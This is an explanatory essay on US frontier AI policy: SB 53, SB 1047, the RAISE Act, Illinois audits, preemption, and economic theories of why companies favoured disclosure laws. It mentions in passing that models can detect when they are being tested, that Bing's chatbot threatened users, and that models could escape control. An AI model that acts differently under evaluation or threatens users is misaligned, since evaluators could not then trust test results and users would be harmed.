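# Why frontier AI companies favoured transparency laws over liability and licensing

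## The kinds of rule in dispute and the parties to it

Since 2023, American legislators have been arguing about what the law should require of the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some bills would make these companies publish how they guard against catastrophe. Others would require outside audits, make developers pay when their models cause harm, or require an authority's approval before a model is released. Several of the companies came to support the publication rules, known as transparency laws, while many of them fought liability and prior approval. The companies say the science is too young for anything more prescriptive, while their critics say they chose the rules that would burden them least. The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary, because two bills with similar titles can differ in the clause a company cares about.

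### Frontier models and the compute line

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes such models as large systems, trained on vast datasets, that people reuse across many applications. That description is too loose for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether the law applies to it. Legislators have mostly settled on counting the additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. Engineers can estimate the total before training begins.

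SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the full text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold for models that pose "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25. European regulators may also consider other factors, such as the number of business users, according to the official analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

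Engineers use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters would then pass 10^25 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens, and 10^26 after about 17 trillion.

Compute is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold may come to miss dangerous models. To address this, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

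Most of the bills add a financial test. Under SB 53, anyone who crosses the compute line is a "frontier developer", but the heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, used the cost of the model instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* gives the test as more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Business groups attacked SB 53's revenue test, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The objection had some merit, and the expert group that advised California's governor had raised it too. But dropping the test would have imposed the same paperwork on start-ups.

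The laws also cover only a narrow set of harms. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. This definition excludes a chatbot that gives one person seriously harmful medical advice. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, calls "substantially harmonized" with California's.

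### Safety frameworks and the four instruments

Nearly every bill in this history relies on safety frameworks, a type of document that the companies themselves invented. In a safety framework, a developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, and describes the tests that would detect them and the safeguards the developer would then apply. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have similar documents. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and his office presented it as a way of turning such promises into law.

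SB 53 regulates through **disclosure**. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, introduces one such framework. Each developer sets its own level of safety, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its framework or makes false statements about it. A developer can therefore comply with the law while following a lax framework.

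**Independent audit** adds an outside check, which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as a move away from relying on what developers report about themselves. From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit them, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law" according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that these auditors confirm that a company has complied with its own standards. An auditor could therefore pass a company whose standards are poor. The word "audit" is also used for proposals to have outsiders evaluate the models themselves, which is a different and more demanding job.

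**Liability** means a legal duty to pay for harm that one's model causes or contributes to. People who are injured can already sue under ordinary law, and SB 53 leaves those remedies in place. The disputes have been over whether to add to this liability or reduce it. Under SB 1047, which would have added to it, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model at the bill's $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. California's attorney general could also have sought damages.

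SB 1047's penalties also applied to a model that posed an imminent risk to public safety, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Lawyers call this pre-harm enforcement, and discussions of the bill's liability rules tend to overlook it. A company might accept paying for a disaster but object to being sued before one has happened, so its position on one is weak evidence of its position on the other.

**Approval before release** requires a developer to obtain a licence or permission before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs its regulator's approval before selling a drug. Under the other three instruments, a developer may release a model when it chooses and is accountable for it afterwards. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. None of the three state laws requires approval before release.

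Several proposals fall between transparency rules and licensing. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Such a ban does not require developers to get official approval before release. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under such a gate, a model would have to be tested before deployment, but its developer would not necessarily need a permit. Anthropic has proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models, which would leave developers free to release a model unless the government intervened. The usefulness of that power would depend on how dangerous a model must appear before the government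 may block it.

### Preemption

In the United States, a federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress required frontier developers only to publish their frameworks. Illinois could keep its audits if that law were a floor, but a ceiling would void them and leave the country with less regulation than before. A company can therefore sincerely support a federal safety bill and end up with lighter duties than it has now.

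The three state laws already have much of the force of a national one because developers release the same models everywhere, which raises the stakes of any federal law. A House draft from June 2026 would have set a temporary ceiling by freezing state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In exchange, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other signers of a letter to Senate leaders called for a floor, meaning binding federal standards that left states free to add their own.

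States also preempt their cities' rules. SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and does not itself apply where federal law preempts it.

### Who the parties are

Six AI developers are relevant to this dispute. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and has built its reputation on safety. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google develops its Gemini models through Google DeepMind. Meta for years released models that anyone could download and alter, so it is particularly worried about being held responsible for what other people do with them. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, sells computing power for AI, and builds its own models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

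Investors and trade groups are also parties to the dispute. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that has stakes in many AI start-ups and has long opposed AI regulation, including SB 1047. The Consumer Technology Association represents a wide range of technology firms and runs the annual CES trade show. Technology companies fund Chamber of Progress, a smaller group that aims its arguments at the centre-left.

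Two non-profits appear repeatedly on the other side of the dispute. Encode, which began as a youth movement called Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 53 and signed the September 2026 letter. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which is closer to a research institute than a campaign group, promotes policies that keep later choices open, an approach it calls "radical optionality".

The companies split over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI progress would not wait for Washington. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress were lobbying against the bill at the time, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI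 safety bill, SB 53*. In its register of positions dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic among the supporters and did not list OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI on either side.

Silence of that sort is hard to interpret because a large company can let a trade group oppose a bill for it, and readers can't tell from the group's letter which members asked for it. The Chamber of Progress position therefore can't be assumed to be that of any one developer, and a developer that didn't sign can't be assumed to be neutral.

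By late 2026 the positions had moved again. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois audit bill while trade groups criticised it, according to the aggregator Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. In June 2026 Anthropic declared in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". It proposed rules for models above the lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and said Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. In September OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

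In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company said within days that it would revise the text. Claims about what "the AI companies" want therefore need to specify which company and when.

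### The nine cases

1. May 2023: OpenAI and Microsoft call for licences for the most powerful models.
2. September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
3. September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's transparency law.
4. December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, with changes agreed after its passage in June.
5. 2025 to 2026: Members of Congress and the White House try to block state AI laws.
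6. 2026: Illinois legislators consider SB 3444, a bill to protect developers from liability.
7. May to July 2026: Illinois passes and enacts SB 315, with its yearly outside audits.
8. June to September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI propose federal rules that go beyond transparency.
9. October 2026: Politico publishes Anthropic's draft federal bill.

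## The argument for requiring disclosure before setting safety standards

The companies' main public argument for transparency laws was that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a frontier model was safe enough, so a law that set a safety standard would probably set a bad one. A law that made developers publish their tests and safeguards would place little burden on them and would supply the knowledge needed to write a better standard. Legislators could then tighten the rules. Anthropic made this case most fully, but academics and a former OpenAI researcher made many of the same points, so the argument should be assessed separately from the question of who gains by it.

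### Why a safety standard was hard to write

A safety standard requires a way to measure whether a model meets it. If a statute barred the release of any model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, a regulator would need a test to identify such models, and in 2025 there was no agreed test. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the resulting working group released the following June, described existing evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do.

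The group gave the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. That result shows that the model knows a lot of virology, but not how far an untrained person could get with its help in a real laboratory, which is what the statute would have to address. The group also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may understate the danger. Even critics of the wait-for-evidence position accept that the tests are weak. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to assess harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

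Tests also go out of date. In October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real-world coding problems. A year later the company's newest model solved 49%, according to Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024. If a legislator in 2023 had chosen a score of 40% to flag models with dangerous programming ability, a model would have passed that threshold within a year, without anyone having established that it was the right one. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, argues that evaluation methods become outdated "within months" and that rigid government standards would therefore backfire.

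Anthropic also drew on its own experience. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company had repeatedly drawn lines in its Responsible Scaling Policy that seemed important beforehand and silly afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic added that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of compliance effort could easily go to items that matter little, while companies missed some of the largest risks. These are a regulated company's claims about its own compliance work, and the 95% seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. But Anthropic wrote its policy itself and knew more about its models than any legislature did, which makes the difficulty of setting good rules in advance easier to believe.

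The argument is weaker against standards set by a regulator than against standards written into statute, because an agency that could revise its tests every year could avoid much of the problem. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe building codes that evolve with engineering knowledge, and pesticide rules under which officials re-evaluate products as the science changes. Amodei answers, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make such trade-offs well, in which case the next step would be to get them that information.

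### What disclosure was supposed to supply

Much of that information is internal to the companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 developers on what they make public. The developers averaged 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects once in use.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, addressed this gap in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047 and still did after its veto, but both were deeply uncertain about where AI was heading. Forecasts for the coming decade ranged from a change comparable to the arrival of word processing to machines more capable than people. They argued that the public cannot deliberate about systems it knows nothing about,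 and so might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should.

Their proposal would have required developers to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans. The federal AI Safety Institute could share this information without naming the company. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train into their models, along with their safety cases, which are reasoned explanations of why a model will not cause a catastrophe. Outsiders would read and criticise the safety cases, but no regulator would have to approve them. Employees who reported dangers would get protections modelled on those in SB 1047.

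Kokotajlo and Ball called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation. A badly designed disclosure rule wastes staff time, whereas a bad safety standard can block a useful model or certify a dangerous one. This difference let people who disagreed about the size of the risk agree on disclosure. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that also included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about AI's dangers.

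Large developers already run tests and write up the results for internal use, so Bommasani and colleagues expected publication to add little cost. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that companies use only in-house: once a developer has set up the reporting process, each further report should be comparatively cheap. This holds for companies that already test thoroughly but is less obvious for others. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden.

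Anthropic's proposals became narrower as they became more detailed. In October 2024 it urged governments to act within eighteen months. It wanted developers to publish safety policies and risk evaluations, with "some mechanism" for checking that the statements were accurate. It admitted that publication would not be enough, since "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It therefore argued that regulators should give companies a reason to adopt effective policies, perhaps by naming the threats a policy must cover or by setting standards it must meet.

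The July 2025 version, which Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* sets out in legislative outline, would have covered only the largest developers. The company floated cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. A covered developer would have had to:

- publish a safety framework, and name a corporate officer responsible for it;
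- publish a system card, a document summarising a model's tests, results and safeguards, with each new model or substantial new capability;
- certify publicly that it was following its framework, and briefly justify any redactions.

Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have made it illegal to lie about compliance. A state or federal attorney general could have sought civil penalties for material violations, but the developer would have had 30 days to correct them. The proposal no longer included an outside check on accuracy or any pressure to adopt a strong framework instead of a weak one. Anthropic may have dropped these because it wanted, as it said in 2024, something "a critical mass of stakeholders" could support. Without them, the proposal is open to the objection that Anthropic itself had raised nine months earlier.

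The California working group, whose motto was "trust but verify", called for independent evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents in addition to disclosure. The group took no position on any bill, but SB 53 adopted much of its reasoning, and Anthropic cited the group's work when it endorsed the bill.

### When waiting for evidence pays

A little arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Let a correct safety rule avert a loss L, and let a wrong rule cost K in wasted effort, lost benefits or false reassurance. A rule written today is correct with probability q, so its expected value is qL − (1 − q)K. Suppose legislators instead require disclosure, learn from it and write the rule later. The later rule is correct with a higher probability, r, but the wait exposes society to an expected harm of hL. That path is worth rL − (1 − r)K − hL. Waiting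 is the better choice when

(r − q)(L + K) > hL.

With the invented values L = 100, K = 40, q = 0.4 and r = 0.7, the rule written today is worth 40 − 24 = 16. The later rule is worth 70 − 12 = 58, before subtracting the harm done in the meantime. The gain from waiting is therefore 42, so waiting is better only if the expected harm during the wait is less than 42% of the loss the rule is meant to prevent (h < 0.42).

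That is a generous allowance, but it depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Gain from waiting | Waiting wins while h is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0.42 |
| Legislators can repair a wrong rule cheaply (K = 10) | 33 | 0.33 |
| The catastrophe is ten times larger (L = 1,000) | 312 | 0.31 |
| Legislators already know more (q = 0.6) | 14 | 0.14 |
| Disclosure teaches them little (r = 0.5) | 14 | 0.14 |

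A larger potential catastrophe weakens the case for requiring disclosure first only to a limited extent, because however large L becomes, the limit on h never falls below r − q, which is 0.3 here. Growing risk weakens the case mainly by raising h, since a year's delay does more harm when the models in use are more dangerous. If legislators learn nothing from disclosure, r equals q, and acting now is better than waiting whenever delay does any harm.

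Legislators face the same choice again after the first wait. Suppose that wait succeeds and they now have a 0.7 chance of writing a correct rule. If another year would raise that only to 0.75, the gain from waiting is 7, and h must stay below 0.07 for waiting to be worthwhile. Anyone who accepts the argument for waiting should therefore expect that it will eventually stop applying. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that it no longer applied.

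Irreversible harm complicates the argument for requiring disclosure first. Climate economists have studied the same problem. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook treatment, compares cutting emissions now with waiting for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action becomes more valuable if learning is slow and tipping points may arrive fast, and severe enough irreversible damage outweighs the value of anything learned by waiting. Frontier AI is changing fast, and it is uncertain how quickly people will learn about it. Some of its harms also can't be undone. For example, a developer that lets the public download a dangerous model cannot recall the copies.

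"Waiting" is a slightly misleading word, since only the legislators wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models two ways of learning about a new technology. People can let time pass, which delays the benefits, or they can scale the technology up, which may commit them irreversibly to something dangerous. A disclosure law does not slow the scaling, so society still learns about the risks largely by building and using more powerful models. This means h is likely to rise while legislators are trying to raise r.

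### Whether disclosure teaches regulators enough

The history that Bommasani and colleagues studied gives little reason to trust disclosure that nobody checks. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they spent decades telling the public that the science was unsettled. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group did not attribute the same motives to AI developers, but it concluded that transparency alone was insufficient and that outsiders had to be able to verify companies' claims. The self-certification in Anthropic's July 2025 framework would not have met that condition.

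*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* offers a partial defence of requiring disclosure. A developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but each report leaves a written record that others could use against it if the truth later came out. This gives companies some reason to be honest, especially about claims that events will eventually test. The incentive is weaker for dangers that stay hidden until a disaster.

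Companies may also fail to comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, including California's AB 2013. Enforcement is weak, and a developer may rationally accept a penalty for disclosing too little rather than invite copyright or privacy claims by disclosing everything. Developers face a similar temptation with safety reports when an honest one could become evidence in a lawsuit.

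Too much information can be a problem as well. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Amodei notes that Anthropic's system cards often run to hundreds of pages. These are useful to specialists, but a small state office that receives several a year may not learn much from them unless it hires people who can read them critically.

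Outside evaluators could help set safety standards if companies let them speak freely. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written just after its author ran a long project to inform the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, complains that evaluators such as the non-profit METR must justify in advance everything they want to publish. It argues that full openness about research would make it easier to work out what the rules should be and to enforce them. No developer proposed anything close to full openness in 2025.

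Even if regulators learn from disclosure, someone has to act on what they learn, and the promise that rules can tighten later was the least developed part of the case. Anthropic's safety policy commits the company in advance to "if-then" rules, but its July 2025 framework contained no equivalent for legislators, such as a finding that would oblige them to consider a binding standard. Frazier, who is sympathetic to the evidence-first approach, wants AI laws to fund data collection and to include sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause would at least force legislators to revisit the law, though under pressure they could use the occasion to weaken it.

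### The charge that calls for evidence serve delay

Casper and colleagues object that the slogan "evidence-based policy" has a bad record. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries facing regulation repeatedly asked for more research, which delayed rules until long after they were needed. Their examples of similar language in the AI debate include Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 and an article by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Casado wanted no departure from existing regulation until people understood AI's "marginal risks", meaning those it adds to the risks of earlier computer systems.

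They also name *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not list. Two of the five later worked on the California report, Li as a co-lead and Percy Liang as a senior adviser. The academic support for evidence-first policy was therefore less separate from the industry than its supporters' university affiliations suggest. This does not make the report's reasoning wrong, and its call for independent verification was, if anything, more demanding than what Anthropic proposed a month later.

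They argue more fundamentally that the available evidence tends to understate danger. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Unprecedented disasters also leave no record beforehand, and the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent might later use the document in court. A legislature that waits for evidence under these conditions may wait a long time, and may wrongly conclude from the lack of evidence that the technology is safe.

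The best reply comes from the same paper. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that the less anyone knows, the stronger the case for process rules that make developers document and report. They criticise postponing transparency, so their criticism does not apply to a company that supports a transparency law.

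The strength of this reply as a defence of the companies depends on how much transparency they supported. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that governments could adopt at once. Anthropic's July 2025 framework included several, including published risk assessments and plans for reducing risk, but left out independent assessment, registration of models with the government and incident reporting. The list also includes letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, so Casper and colleagues meant disclosure to make lawsuits more effective. A developer that supports disclosure but resists liability accepts only part of their proposal.

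Critics can also renew the charge of delay once a disclosure law is in force, because a developer can always ask for another year of reports and the argument includes no threshold for how much evidence is enough. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do, which is a reason not to demand observed harm. They add that inaction would be extremely harmful if those who fear the most extreme risks are right.

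Casado and Anthropic started from a similar premise, that too little was known about AI's risks, but only Anthropic concluded that the law should make companies reveal more. The premise does not support opposing both a safety standard and the disclosure that would inform one, so the trade groups that lobbied against SB 53 needed some other objection.

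## Self-interested explanations and what each one predicts

Even if the argument for disclosure first is sound, the companies may have made it for other reasons. Critics usually attribute their position to regulatory capture. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, and Amodei has objected that critics misapply the concept. The term covers several motives that would lead a company to support quite different laws.

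In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, successful lobbying for a good law is not capture. They say most people in the AI debate use the term more narrowly, for established companies that seek strict rules to block newcomers. The regulation scholars Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when the rule does more harm than good, and weak when the rule serves the public less well than it could but is still better than no rule. A transparency law that companies had watered down might therefore be weakly captured and still worth having.

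### Raising rivals' costs

The narrow usage goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Stigler thought industries usually prefer such controls to cash subsidies because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it.

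Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They imagine a dominant firm with many small competitors. A new rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms cut their output, and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in dominant firm's average cost) > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ)ε<sub>s</sub>]

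Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, while ε and ε<sub>s</sub> measure how strongly customers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. With a 60% share, ε = 1 and ε<sub>s</sub> = 2, the right-hand side is 2.25. A rule that adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost per customer is therefore profitable for that firm if it adds more than $2.25 to its rivals' cost of serving one more customer. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

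Publishing a safety framework costs about the same however many customers a company has, so it works as a barrier mainly by making small companies unprofitable. A compliance bill of $2 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. A company that wanted such a barrier would therefore want the law to apply to small firms, but SB 53 mostly spares them. Its heavier duties apply to about five to eight companies, by Brookings' count. According to the National Law Review, smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses.

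Regulation can also give a developer an advantage over a large rival. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of why firms lobby for climate rules, argues that costly regulation shifts market share towards the firms that can adapt most cheaply. Similarly, a developer with an established testing programme could gain from a law that forced a careless competitor of its own size to build one, and a revenue threshold would not prevent that. The industry's record gives this explanation little support, though. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers in recent decades and have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

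A company seeking a barrier also needs allies who can make a better public case. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the standard example. Baptists campaigned for laws closing bars on Sundays because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because closed bars sent them customers. So we can't infer why a company supported SB 53 from the fact that sincere safety groups supported it too.

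### Forestalling a stricter law

A company may instead support a mild law because it fears a severe one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a related tactic, in which firms voluntarily cut pollution to avert regulation. The firms first choose how much to cut. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a compulsory standard. If the voluntary cuts are large enough, consumers don't lobby. The tactic works only when organising is moderately expensive. If it is too expensive, the firms face no threat of regulation and cut nothing, and if it costs very little, they may be unable to cut enough to dissuade consumers from lobbying.

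As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues used American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as a measure of the threat of regulation. They also tentatively suggested that a federal requirement to publish toxic releases had increased that threat. If so, a company trying to prevent stricter AI rules should be wary of informative disclosure, and would prefer a law that let it choose what to report.

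In their model, forestalling a stricter rule can leave everyone better off, because consumers who could fight for that rule give up only when the voluntary offer is good enough. That depends on consumers being able to tell what the offer gives them. The risk that a frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe is much harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

Supporting a mild statute goes further than voluntary restraint, but the same logic applies. Suppose a company sees a 30% chance of a strict law that would cost it $100 million, an expected cost of $30 million. If backing a mild law that costs $5 million reduces that chance to 10%, the company's total expected cost falls to $15 million. It would gain from backing any mild law that had this effect and cost less than $20 million.

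Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, found this kind of hedging in American climate politics. They call a firm's support for a law sincere when the law fits its economic interests, so a firm can be "sincere" for purely commercial reasons. Support is strategic when the firm would prefer no law but expects something worse. They expect strategic support to be less durable because it can turn back into opposition once the threat recedes.

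A company that wants to keep competitors out should favour an expensive law, since a rule that costs them nothing excludes none of them. A company trying to forestall a strict law should want the cheapest substitute that legislators will accept, ideally one that requires only what it already does. The same law can serve both motives. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Such a law would be cheap for its sponsor under either explanation, so telling the two apart requires looking at what it costs competitors.

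### Protection from lawsuits

A transparency law can also help a developer defend itself in court. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A legislature could decide that publishing a safety framework and following it counts as reasonable care, which would defeat many claims before trial. It could instead have courts presume reasonable care from compliance but let the injured person try to rebut that presumption.

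If a developer faced a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion judgment, its expected loss would be $20 million a year. A defence that defeated three-quarters of such claims would be worth $15 million a year, enough to cover substantial compliance costs. The defence would also be worth more as models became more dangerous, while the duty to publish might stay much the same.

SB 53 contains no such defence. American courts often accept compliance with a statute as some evidence of reasonable care, so complying with SB 53 may still help a developer a little in court. But the law also adds legal risks. Misleading disclosures "may now result in civil liability", according to the law firm ZwillGen, and an injured person could point to a published promise that the developer broke. A company that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits would have had good reason to demand a defence clause or oppose the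 bill. Support for SB 53 is therefore poor evidence of this motive, and Illinois's liability bill, SB 3444, is a better test.

### Reputation with customers, staff and officials

A developer may gain goodwill by publicly supporting regulation. If two developers have similar models, a bank's risk committee may find it easier to justify choosing the one on record as supporting regulation. A safety researcher deciding where to work, or an official deciding whom to consult, may reason similarly. If the law is likely to pass anyway, a developer gives up almost nothing by endorsing it.

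Vormedal and Meckling describe how European retailers, fearing for their brands, switched in the mid-1990s from opposing restrictions on genetically modified food imports to supporting them. They also describe bandwagons, in which each firm that endorses a law makes it more awkward for the others not to. A company acting for its reputation would therefore take positions that please its audience, and would care more about endorsing a law than about the law's contents.

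Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Private lobbying would be the best evidence of a reputational motive, but outsiders seldom see it. The motive also restrains companies to some extent, because a company that expects watchdogs to expose inconsistencies has a reason to keep its private conduct in line with its public statements.

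### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024, before the main fight over SB 1047. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks and other non-profits in the United States and Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

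Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted it. One said that developers had not yet commercialised their products, which is no longer true. The other, an economist, said that the idea of barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps most companies out. That objection is still reasonable, although DeepSeek's success suggests that it does not apply to every competitor.

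When shown a list of methods of influence, the experts named agenda-setting as important in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Some worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later built on such documents. A company trying to forestall stricter rules would have hoped for that, but so would one that sincerely thought its framework was a good model. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured.

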